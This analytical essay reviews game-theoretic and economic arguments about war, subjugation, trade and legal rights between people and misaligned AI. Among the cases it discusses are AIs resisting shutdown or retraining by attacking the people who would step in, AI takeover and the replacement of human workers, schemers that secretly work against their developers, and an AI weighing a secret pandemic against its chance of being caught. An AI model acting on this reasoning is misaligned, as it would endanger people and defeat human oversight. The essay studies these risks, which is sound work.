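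Goldstein accepts this limit and confines his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares conflict with a far more powerful AI to people stepping on anthills, which nobody would study as a conflict between strategic opponents. Some critics go further and say a superintelligence would be more like a hurricane or an asteroid than a rival, because it would have no interest in negotiating. They are right about an AI with nothing to gain or fear from people, but seem wrong about any AI, however clever, that still needs human engineers to keep its power on.

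Another objection is that AI might pass through the human-level stage so quickly that there would hardly be time for a war. Goldstein describes that stage as wide, which would be wrong if an intelligence explosion took a few weeks. But as long as an AI depended on people for hardware and power, it could be superhuman at programming and still lose a war to them. A short stage would also make preventive war more tempting, since people would know that their best chance was about to disappear.

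Some writers who expect peace between unequal powers note that people could probably wipe out jellyfish if they made it a priority, but swimmers find it easier to avoid them. Rival gangs are often violent but seldom try to destroy each other completely. Such a campaign gets harder the longer it goes on, because the survivors hide, adapt and hit back. These writers add that greater power would make it easier for an AI to avoid people as well as to kill them, so power alone is no reason to expect it to kill them.

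That last point is sound, but the examples are reassuring partly because people and jellyfish want such different things. People have done much more harm to species that lived on land they wanted to farm, and rarely through anything like a war. An AI would start out using the same electricity and computers as people. The argument from rising costs also works only while the weaker side can still hit back, so it is another version of the bargaining model and has the same limit.

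A war also requires each side to be organised enough to fight. Goldstein doesn't think AIs would need a formal government for this. A single powerful system could be one side, and so could many copies of one model. He imagines AI workers starting with strikes and later pooling money to defend themselves, or AIs fighting a civil war inside a weak state. Critics object that neither humanity nor AI is likely to act as one party. That seems right, but it doesn't make war less likely, because there could be people and AIs on both sides.

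### War between states over AI

People might also fight each other over AI before any system escaped. Rendall and colleagues include such a war in their triple risk, and Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, argues that a race to build it would probably lead to one. He thinks there are only four ways a race could end:

1. The racers agree to stop, or somebody forces them to.
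2. One of them wins and stops the others.
3. They destroy each other's ability to continue.
4. Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre doubts that the first will happen while each country believes its rivals would rush ahead without it. To win, a country would have to stop everyone else from catching up, and the others would see this coming. Governments with armies and nuclear weapons would then try to steal the technology or destroy it. They might start by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories, but he expects this to escalate because they would believe their survival was at stake. He thinks the fourth case, in which either the AIs escape control or several hostile states each have an extremely powerful one, also looks like war. He concludes that a race ends either in catastrophic conflict or with AI as the winner.

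Much of this is the logic of preventive war, with the state that is falling behind in the position that people had in the earlier example. The leading state could promise not to abuse its advantage, but its rivals could not hold it to that promise. Aguirre adds that they would feel threatened whether or not the leader could control its AI, since an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone and an obedient one would still endanger the leader's enemies.

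A nuclear war would be so destructive, though, that the same logic might favour peace. If war destroyed half the pot in the earlier example instead of a fifth, attacking now would be worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.4 to the declining side. Peace could be worth as much as 1 + 3 × 0.55 = 2.65, but only 1.15 if the other side took everything it could once it became stronger. So the threat of destruction makes a deal possible, but the declining side might not trust it.

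Sabotage also doesn't have to escalate. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which Goldstein gives as an example of preventive action, was a single raid and didn't start a wider war. An AI project might be harder to stop this way, because its owner could spread the work across many data centres and keep copies of the model elsewhere, so the attacker might have to keep attacking.

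Aguirre describes a way out of the race. Late in the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders realized that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker, and they later agreed to large cuts in their arsenals. Governments that believed nobody could control a superintelligence would have a similar reason to stop, since winning the race would then be as bad as losing it. He wants them to agree to limit the computing power used for AI, and he thinks they could enforce the limits because so few companies make the necessary chips. His bleak conclusion therefore applies to governments that still think they can win.

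In a war of this kind, people would be fighting each other and might still control every AI involved, so it would differ from the war in the three-outcome view. It could make losing control more likely, since governments at war would have little time for safety tests. It could also break out after a rogue AI escaped. If the AI had spread to servers in several countries, one government might want to bomb data centres that another depended on, and the AI would have good reason to encourage the dispute.

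## Whether an AI would gain more by ruling or trading with people

In the bargaining model, the share that people can demand shrinks towards zero as an AI becomes certain of winning a war. But an AI that could take everything might still do better by leaving people some of it, if they would otherwise stop making things it wants. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, University of Mississippi economist Thompson (2026) works out when that would be true, drawing on older research into what restrains rulers and bandits.

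The AI in Thompson's model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson starts with people who can defend their property and then removes their protections one at a time.

### When people can punish theft or leave

In the first case, the AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can let the theft go, or they can spend resources to take the zinc back and punish the AI, perhaps by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal the zinc and go unpunished, but it would rather buy the zinc than steal it and be punished.

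The outcome depends on whether people would carry out their threat to punish theft. If a theft costs them $10 million and punishing it costs $4 million, they will punish it. The AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. If punishing the theft costs $15 million, they won't do it, so the AI steals the zinc. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

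An AI could exploit this by stealing often, in amounts too small to be worth punishing. People might respond by punishing small thefts at a loss to discourage later ones. This first game has only one round, so it can't represent either strategy.

In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI can take everything this year and lose much of its future income when people leave, or it can keep them by taking less each year, which Thompson calls skimming. A patient AI skims, and the AIs compete for people by stealing less.

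For this to work, at least one rival has to take less than the local AI would. Thompson suggests a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. People also have to be able to leave. Engineers could move and perhaps take some of their machines, but they couldn't take the ore. The more an AI profits from its people, the more reason it has to close the border, and an AI too strong to punish could probably close it. The rivals might also agree not to take in each other's refugees.

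In this argument, competition between AIs protects people, whereas Christiano thought it was the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. Both views could be right, depending on what the AIs compete for. AIs that compete for what people produce have a reason to treat people well, but if they compete for the land and energy that people use, an AI that spares people falls behind those that don't.

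### One AI rules alone

In the third case, people have no moves because they can neither punish the AI nor leave. What happens to them depends on what benefits the AI most.

Thompson relies on an idea the economist Mancur Olson published in 1993. A bandit who is passing through takes everything he can carry, because anything he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out will be there for next year's harvest. If he takes everything, the farmers will have no seed and no reason to plant, so he does better by taking a regular share. Olson called this stake in the subjects' future output an *encompassing interest*.

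An AI that ruled alone would have such a stake in human output. Suppose that:

- S is what it gains in the first year if it seizes everything;
- T is what it collects each year if it taxes people and leaves them enough to keep working;
- s is what it can still take each year after a seizure, when people have lost most of their reason to produce;
- δ is its discount factor, so a gain next year is worth δ times the same gain now.

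Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T / (1 − δ). Seizing everything is worth S in the first year and s in every later year, or S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI therefore prefers to tax if

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing. The denominator is how much its yearly takings would fall after the year of a seizure. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 1, the threshold is 4/9, or about 0.44. At a discount factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 12 and seizing 11. At 0.4, taxing is worth 10 and seizing about 10.7.

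An AI with a discount factor of 0.44 would be extremely impatient, since it would value a tonne of zinc next year at less than half a tonne now. It would gain even less by killing everyone than by taking everything they own, because nobody would be left to rob, so s would be 0 and the threshold would drop to 0.4.

The result depends on how much the AI can collect each year without ruining production. If it could take only 2 instead of 6, the threshold would rise to 8/9, or about 0.89.

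Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan. That doesn't seem to follow, because being able to survive for a million years doesn't make an AI care about what happens during them.

Insecurity could also make a patient AI behave like an impatient one. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95, but each year it has a 60% chance of being overthrown by a rival and losing everything. It would value next year's tax at 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 of this year's, which is below the threshold, so it would seize everything now. People might therefore be in the most danger from an AI that had just taken power and wasn't sure of keeping it.

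Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, because such systems should be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire by making a powerful AI more grasping. A short-sighted AI may be both less likely to take over and more destructive if it does. People would have to weigh how much the design reduced the chance of a takeover against how much it increased the harm from one.

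He also suggests the AI might limit its own power. Suppose people produce 10 a year when the AI takes 6. If it credibly promised never to take more than 40%, they might invest more and produce 20. The AI would then collect 8 instead of 6, and people would keep 12 instead of 4. Human rulers have sometimes accepted such limits. But an AI that nobody could punish could break its promise once people had built the new mines, so they would need some other reason to believe it.

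### Autocracy and slavery

Life under this AI fits the definition of submission well. People obey because resistance would fail, and the AI decides how much they keep of what they produce.

Thompson extends the same logic to slavery. An AI that owned people and paid them nothing would still want them to be productive. If food, medical care and education raised their output by more than they cost, a patient owner would provide them. Torture that reduced output would be a waste. He concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty".

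The argument only rules out gratuitous cruelty, and cruelty can be profitable. Overseers on slave plantations whipped people to make them work faster. An owner has a reason to keep a worker alive only while that costs less than getting another. In much of the Caribbean, deaths among enslaved people outnumbered births for generations, and planters kept buying captives from Africa to replace the dead.

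The model also treats humanity as a single producer, so it can't show how many people the AI would keep alive, or which ones. Under a tax, families can feed their children and elderly relatives from what they have left, whereas a slave owner decides who eats. If a few million miners and engineers could produce all the zinc that human labour could usefully supply, the AI's interest in output would give it no reason to feed the other eight billion people.

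So the model is a reason to doubt extinction, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who fears subjugation. Thompson describes people in this case as avoiding catastrophe, but some of the writers he is answering define the word differently. He quotes Joe Carlsmith's warning that people could end up "permanently disempowered", which describes people who have no choices left in the game. A defender of the three-outcome view could accept the whole argument as an explanation of why submission is more likely than extinction.

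### A single chance to take

In the fourth case, the AI has no long-term stake in people. It gets one chance to take their zinc, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the zinc and none expects to keep it. The AI then looks like Olson's roving bandit, who takes everything.

But now people move first, choosing whether to produce a lot of zinc or only enough for themselves. If they produce a lot, the AI steals it. If they produce very little, stealing is hardly worth the effort, and the AI can ignore them or pay them in advance to make more. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trading with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

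Let E be what the AI gains from buying zinc, I what it gains from ignoring people and using its effort elsewhere, and β its discount factor for the wait between paying and receiving the zinc. It pays in advance if

βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I / E.

With E = 5 and I = 3, for example, the AI pays if β is at least 0.6. Once it has paid, people keep their side of the deal because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. If the AI is less patient than that, it leaves them alone with just enough to live on, so people survive in both cases.

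Thompson presents this as the bleakest of his four cases, but his own payoffs suggest otherwise when the AI is patient. People paid in advance get their best possible result, the same as from selling the zinc in a normal market. The AI that rules alone taxes them and gives them nothing in return. A single encounter is hard to compare with an endless series, but on these assumptions people would be better off facing an AI that can rob them only once.

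That odd result arises because the AI can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but can't order them to work. An AI that stays long enough to collect zinc it has paid for could also stay long enough to punish people who refused to make any. If it could force them to produce, they would lose the advantage of having nothing to steal.

Their refusal would be more effective for work that is hard to force. A guard can measure how much ore a miner digs, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is hiding a good idea. But a superintelligence would probably judge engineers better than a human guard does, and it would need their ideas less.

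### Whether human work would be worth having

Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on an economics blog, welcomed an earlier version of the paper as a rare attempt at a formal model, but added that no single paper should be the final word. Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply since. The model's main weakness is that in each of its four cases, people make something that the AI wants and can't get more cheaply without them. Economists and AI researchers were already arguing about this issue.

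Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote, using the principle of *comparative advantage*. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending its time on that task. The AI might be better than people at both mining zinc and designing spacecraft. If an hour of its attention is worth far more spent on spacecraft, it does best to leave the mining to people.

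Economics writer Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion. With a certain amount of computing power, an AI can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Although the AI is five times as productive at medicine, the total is $2,200 if it does the engineering and the human sees the patient. If the AI sees the patient instead, the total is $1,000 because the engineering doesn't get done.

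This works because computing power is limited and human doctors don't use any. Smith concedes that people and AI compete for energy and land. If AI's owners could profitably turn more and more energy into computing power, they might bid up energy prices until people couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI's owners or limiting how much energy AI can use. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a forum post, similarly gives human ownership of AIs as one reason workers won't be displaced as horses were. These answers are reasonable if people remain in charge, but they don't help after people have lost control.

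### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living

Comparative advantage determines who should do which task but, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, not what anyone earns for doing it.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how wages could collapse even if everyone had a job. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker adds to output. If software can do any job a person can, running more copies of it has the same effect as adding workers. In a common model of the economy, output is

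Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories, and A is the level of technology. The wage is then proportional to Lᵃ⁻¹. If a is 0.6 and AI makes the labour force a thousand times larger while everything else stays the same, the wage falls by a factor of about 16 (1,000 to the power of 0.4).

AI workers would also build factories and invent things, which Epoch AI accepts might raise wages for many years. But technology probably can't improve forever, and nobody can manufacture more land, so the competition would eventually push wages down towards what it costs to keep a worker going. When all workers were human, wages couldn't stay below the cost of food, because people who couldn't afford to eat died and the survivors' wages recovered. If a machine could do the same work on less energy than a person needs, wages could settle below what people need to eat. Epoch AI guesses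 that the chance of this is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages, though his results also pose a problem for Thompson's argument. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has advised Anthropic on economics since 2025. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every job, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. In his model, people can earn no more than the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If replacing a miner for an hour used computing power that could produce $30 of value elsewhere, the miner couldn't earn more than $30 for that hour. Wages stay positive and are higher on average than before, but the economy grows so large that workers' share of it falls towards zero.

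He also explains why AI wouldn't leave the essential jobs to people. If it specialised in engineering and people did all the mining, the supply of engineering would keep growing while the supply of metal stayed the same. To keep the economy growing, the AI would have to mine too. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one ends up producing both goods. This undermines Thompson's footnote, because an AI that wanted ever more paperclips could not leave its zinc supply to a fixed number of human miners.

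Fortune's *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (2026) presents Restrepo's research as reassuring because it suggests that some work might stay human when automating it isn't worth the computing power. His examples include crafts, literature and hospitality. People would still value such work, but an AI with a goal such as acquiring zinc would have no use for it, so these jobs would give the AI little reason to keep anyone alive.

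In the very long run, human work might be a negligible share of all work done. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of up to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that total computing power might eventually reach 10⁵⁴ calculations a second. On those figures, eight billion people would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. That share is far smaller than the trillionth of its resources that Christiano thought an AI might gain by killing everyone.

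Human work would keep its value if machines could not do some essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model so that computers can do all mental work but at least one necessary physical job still requires people. If physical work accounts for 20% of the value of output in this model, workers keep earning 20% however much computing power grows. An AI would then have a lasting reason to keep people alive. It is hard to think of a physical job that no machine could ever do, but an AI might need human technicians for a long time before it had machines to replace them.

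### Trade that people can't refuse

All these wage models also assume that people own their labour. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on LessWrong, traces this assumption to David Ricardo's original theory of trade. In his best-known example, England and Portugal both gain by trading cloth for wine because either could refuse and supply itself. In the post's variation, an English dictator conquers Portugal. He would still gain by assigning each country the work it does relatively well, but he would decide whether the Portuguese gained too, because they would face death if they refused to obey.

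*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people if they already have protections it can't break. Without those protections, the possibility of trade won't keep people safe, because the resources they use may be worth more to the AI than anything they could sell it.

Yudkowsky makes the same argument in his essay about sunlight. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but it wasn't always worth paying for their hay. Europeans could have profited by trading with Native Americans, but some decided the land was worth more to them than the trade. He adds that it would be strange if people could do more with a patch of sunlight than a superintelligence could, by the superintelligence's own standards.

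A commenter on the post about horses notes that the US horse population fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since recovered to more than 6 million. People now keep horses mostly because they enjoy riding them. If an AI kept people for a similar reason, its attitude to them would matter more than what they produced.

Human help could even leave an AI worse off. Another commenter imagines a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Most parents would refuse even if the toddler worked for free, because they would have to supervise and might lose the ingredients. An AI that had to explain each job to people, wait for them and check the results might also refuse free human labour.

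### An extension: machines that could replace people

Thompson's ruler can tax people or seize what they own, but it can't replace them. Adding that choice changes the result.

Suppose, as before, that the AI can tax people for T = 6 a year. It can also spend K = 5 once to put machines on the land and energy that people use. The machines start work immediately and produce R = 8 a year after their running costs. Replacing people is better for the AI than taxing them if

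R / (1 − δ) − K > T / (1 − δ), or δ > 1 − (R − T) / K.

With these numbers, the threshold is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The table gives the total value of each choice to AIs with different levels of patience, and the highest value in each row is in bold.

| Discount factor | Seize everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **10.4** | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 11 | **12** | 11 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 60 | **75** |

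People are safe only in the middle row. In the original model, more patience always makes the AI gentler. Here, an AI with a discount factor above 0.6 is patient enough to invest in machines that will keep producing more than people ever would, so its patience endangers people.

Machines could be better for the AI than people even if they were less productive. If people produce 10 a year and need 4 to live and keep working, the AI gets only 6, so it would gain more from machines that produced 7 after running costs. If the machines also became cheaper, so that K fell to 2 while R stayed at 8, the AI would prefer replacing people to taxing them at any level of patience.

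The example favors people by assuming that the AI must choose between seizing and replacing. If it could do both, taking 10 in the first year while spending 5 on machines that started work in the second, taxing would never be its best choice with these numbers, and the middle row would disappear. At a discount factor of 0.5, replacement would then be worth 13, compared with 12 for taxing.

People might still be safe if machines couldn't produce more for the AI than it could collect from people in tax. They might also survive being replaced if the AI cared about them slightly, or if it could use other land. And the AI might hesitate to build capable machines at all. The economist Joshua Gans suggested in 2018 that a paperclip-making AI might hold back from seizing everything because it couldn't be sure of controlling the AIs it would need for the job. An AI that wanted to replace billions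 of workers would have the same problem controlling its machines that its makers had controlling it, and it might find humans easier to control. Thompson assumes his AI is strong enough not to have this worry.

People who saw the machines coming would have a reason to fight early, because they would expect their side to grow weaker. An AI that expected this would build the machines quietly or persuade people to build them.

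### Willing servants

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book on AI, the biophysicist Stock argues that an AI would not even need to persuade people to serve it. He imagines an AI that secretly wants people to build power stations and data centres, mine rare earths and put microphones everywhere. People already do all of this for pay, many of them late into the night, so he sees no reason for an AI to enslave or exterminate them. He also doubts that it would fight them for the Earth, because machines work best in a cold vacuum, away from water.

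AI gets a lot of willing help at present, and any AI that escaped today would depend on people for chips and electricity. But people build data centres because other people pay them to, and they could stop. They can also keep an AI's power on without obeying it. Helping AI in this way isn't submission, at least until people depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off.

It might not last, either. Stock describes how an AI could get rid of people if it ever tired of them, though he doesn't believe in such scenarios. It would serve them for a century while they handed over their farms, factories and transport and trained robots to do everything they now do. Then it would turn itself off everywhere. He expects 95% of people would die within months. The AI would later switch itself back on, hunt down the survivors and find its machinery almost untouched.

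The story has gaps, such as how an AI that has turned itself off would know when to wake up, but it illustrates the replacement problem well. At the start, people do the jobs that are too messy for robots, and by the end robots do them all. Somewhere in between, the AI stops gaining anything from its servants, although nobody's treatment changes and nobody has a reason to rebel.

### What people could offer an AI that needs nothing

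Thompson briefly considers an AI that is already self-sufficient, which wouldn't bother to steal from people but might harm them in passing, for example by polluting their air. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, and they would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. This follows the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining costs are low enough, a polluter and its victims can agree on a payment that leaves both better off.

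People might be willing to pay the AI but have nothing to offer it. In this case, it doesn't need human labour or goods, it could take people's land, and money would be useless to it unless it wanted to buy something from someone. Coase's bargain also works only if both sides will keep it, and Thompson admits that the cost of enforcing the deal would have to be low.

To have any bargaining power, people would need something that the AI wanted and couldn't make for itself or take by force. They might offer not to sabotage its machines, but that would be worth something only while they could do real damage. They might offer honest opinions if its training had left it caring about human approval. It is hard to think of much else they could offer. An AI that wanted something from people would also have a reason to threaten more pollution once it learned that they would make concessions to avoid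 it.

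## Legal rights and negotiated agreements with AI systems

An AI that needs nothing from people has little reason to bargain with them, but at an earlier stage it would probably still need them and could still lose a war. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that governments should change the law before that stage ends. They want capable, misaligned AIs to have the same rights as corporations to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. The purpose is human safety, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer. If the argument is right, the third premise, that no agreement would hold, is false for at least some AIs.

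### The game without law

Under current law an AI is property. Its owner can delete it, retrain it or keep everything it earns, and the police would help the owner if the AI resisted. Salib and Goldstein think a company would want to replace even a moderately misaligned AI, since one whose goals overlap 40% with the company's is worth much less than one whose goals overlap 80%. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to resist. If it killed only the executive who wanted to shut it down, other people would try to stop it, so it would also have a reason to disable everyone who might intervene.

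They model this as a game between people and an AI in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

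Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers, and only their relative sizes matter. They accept that other games could describe the same situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Treating a company's decision to retrain an AI as an all-out attack by humanity probably makes conflict look more certain than it is, since an AI might accept some retraining rather than risk a war.

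### Why a ban on deleting AIs would not be enough

Threatening to punish an AI would add little, because it already expects people to destroy it. A law against deleting AIs or changing their goals looks more promising. People could still make AIs work for them but would have to treat the AIs somewhat better. In the model, an obedient AI then gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people keep exploiting it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

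This peace is fragile because it depends on how much people get from the AI. Let U be what people get if they give the AI no protection and it doesn't fight back, and let t be the part of U they give up to treat it better. The AI obeys only if t is more than 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if U − t is more than 3,000. No level of protection can meet both conditions unless U is more than 4,000.

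An AI would also have good reason to doubt that the protection would last. Everything it gains under such a law comes at people's expense, so people would always be tempted to repeal it.

### How contracts change the payoffs

Trade can make both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Without enforceable contracts, each sale is a small prisoner's dilemma, because a buyer who already has the goods gains by not paying. Courts remove that incentive by making cheats pay damages. The AI also needs property rights, so that its owner can't confiscate the payment, and the right to sue, so that people can't dictate terms by threatening to destroy it.

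A contract not to go to war wouldn't work, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on many ordinary contracts instead. In their model, a completed sale is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends all future sales, and after 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001.

They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more sales were needed. That is wrong for an impatient AI. If δ is its discount factor from one sale to the next, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Otherwise, no number of sales is enough. Frequent sales make this threshold less demanding than it looks. It corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 with one sale a day, and about 0.97 with one a week.

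The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. If an AI could keep its earnings, it could make 1,667 sales and then attack for another 5,000. Only the value of future sales would restrain it, and that value would be small to an AI that expected to stop needing people soon. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a series of sales with no fixed end.

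Even endless trade doesn't guarantee peace. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, like Goldstein's choice between limited and total war, so each side's decision still depends on what it expects the other to do. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 to each side, a side should attack if it thinks the other is more than about 9% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83%.

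For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. People could force a weak AI to work for nothing, so paying it would be a costly way to show that they meant to cooperate. A law would also coordinate people with each other, since few judges would enforce an AI's contract without one, even if they thought enforcing it was sensible.

As evidence that trade discourages violence, Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they come from conflicts in which neither side could replace the other with machines. Trade can also fail to prevent war between equals, as it did in 1914, when Britain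 and Germany were major trading partners.

### How much each side has to depend on the other

People and AI may already depend on each other by the time an AI is strong enough to attack. A later extension of the model varies this starting point, again with invented payoffs. Each pair of numbers below gives a side's payoff from peace, then its payoff from attacking when the other side does not. In the last three rows, "people" means the company or government that controls the AI.

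| Starting conditions | AI | People | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original game | 3,000 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 5,000 | No |
| Moderate dependence | 3,500 / 4,000 | 3,500 / 3,000 | No |
| Deep dependence | 4,000 / 3,000 | 4,000 / 2,000 | Yes |
| A new AI and the company that built it | 4,000 / 1,500 | 4,000 / 2,000 | Yes |
| The same AI once it can survive without the company | 4,000 / 5,000 | 4,000 / 2,000 | No |
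| An AI built into a government's security services | 3,600 / 1,800 | 3,500 / 1,500 | Yes |

Peace can hold only if both sides gain more from it than from a one-sided attack. With moderate dependence, the AI helps to run supply chains and power grids while people control the power stations and data centres. People would prefer peace, but they attack because they can see that the AI would gain by attacking. With deep dependence, the AI needs human workers to maintain and expand its hardware, so it would lose more than it gained by winning a war.

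An AI built into a government's security services is in a similar position. It could defeat the government, but its hardware would start to fail within days without human maintenance. In that case, each side should keep the peace unless it thinks the other is more than about 77% likely to attack. Peace is only one of two stable outcomes, so a bad enough scare could end it.

The two rows about the company are the most worrying. A new AI needs the company's computers and money, and attacking the company might let a rival's AI get ahead. Once the AI finds other places to run and other people to work with, its payoff from attacking rises from 1,500 to 5,000, and peace no longer holds even though its goals haven't changed. The right to own property could speed this up, because an AI could use its earnings to buy its independence.

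### Barnett's case for working within the law

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that as long as no single agent holds nearly all the power, most agents can achieve more by working within the law than by trying to seize control. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post from December 2024, he imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it can own property, it can earn money to buy paperclips rather than turn to theft or violence, for which someone may switch it off and leave it unable to make any. An AI that valued stealing for its own sake would be an exception, but he expects such goals to be rare.

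Barnett thinks this would remain true after AIs became much richer and more capable than people. They could easily defeat people but would have less reason to, just as Jeff Bezos doesn't need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position. Robbing people would also weaken the property laws that protect AIs from each other. He notes that governments don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would worry about being next. AIs have a similar reason to worry, since newer models will make them obsolete too.

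A critic replied beneath the post that an AI would look for ways to cross any legal line if it gained by doing so. Owning property would let the paperclip maker produce more paperclips, but secretly starting a pandemic as well might let it produce even more. Suppose starting a pandemic would double an AI's wealth, with a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything. The AI could still expect, on average, to end up with 1.2 times its present wealth (0.6 × 2). Bargaining wouldn't help much, because offering not to start a pandemic in return for money is extortion, and the AI could make the same threat again five minutes later.

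Barnett answers that well-chosen laws would give the vast majority of AIs no compelling reason to harm people. Better policing would help, since this gamble is no longer worth taking once the chance of getting caught reaches 50%. But his critic also pointed out that human societies depend heavily on most people wanting to fit in and never seriously considering such plans. An AI might consider all of them, and a single undetected pandemic could kill a great many people.

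### Paying misaligned AIs to cooperate

Companies could offer deals to particular AIs without waiting for new laws. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI company in March 2028 that has automated all its software engineering and will soon have a more powerful model. The safety team doesn't know whether the current model is a *schemer*, an AI that secretly works against the people who control it. If it is, its help could be valuable in stopping more dangerous AIs later.

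*Linkpost making deals with early schemers*, a summary by a co-author of the post, describes an offer to pay AIs for revealing their misalignment and cooperating. The offer is meant for schemers that have no reasonable chance of taking over the world and may have no other good options. AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse.

A simple calculation shows why. Let p be an AI's chance of a successful takeover, v the value of the payment as a share of what a takeover would bring it, and c the chance that people pay. If failure brings it nothing, it should accept when

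cv > p.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that people will pay. If it had a 2% chance of taking over, it would accept any payment worth more than 4% of what a takeover would bring. If it had a 50% chance, it would refuse even if people offered it everything.

Some AIs might be much easier to satisfy. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thinks the case for deals is extremely strong because a schemer might get most of what it wants from a tiny fraction of future resources. If that fraction were worth 90% as much to it as a takeover, it would accept a deal whenever its chance of taking over was below 45%, again assuming a 50% chance that people honor the deal.

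People paying an AI to confess to scheming would also need to know whether the confession was true. An AI that wasn't scheming might confess to get the money, and sceptics might not believe a real confession. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. It also proposes treating an AI's acceptance of an offer as a sign that it was scheming, so that researchers could study scheming in tests. That could backfire if the test offers were fake, because AIs that learned about them would have less reason to trust a real one.

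An AI might also take the payment and break its side of the deal. CICERO, an AI system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, persuades human players to form alliances with it and then breaks them. Betrayal often helps a player win Diplomacy and no court punishes it, so CICERO's record is weak evidence of how an AI would behave under enforceable contracts. It does suggest that an AI's promise is unreliable when the AI would gain by breaking it.

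### Whether people would keep their promises

An AI would have at least as much trouble trusting people. *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI remembers and perceives. A company could show it a forged contract or a false bank balance, and it might have no way to check. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore suggests prioritizing deals that people can verifiably complete soon, such as providing an hour of computing time today, over promises about the distant future. Such deals make cheating harder, but a small immediate reward may not change the plans of an AI with large ambitions.

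Other proposals would give the money to a foundation or trust whose trustees had a duty to further the AI's interests. The AI would still need a legal remedy if the trustees betrayed it. Advocates of legal rights add that payment means little to an AI that its owner can switch off indefinitely. Another problem is deciding what to pay the AI with. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that a deal requires one party to want something and the other to know what it is. Property rights would partly solve this, because an AI with money could choose what to buy.

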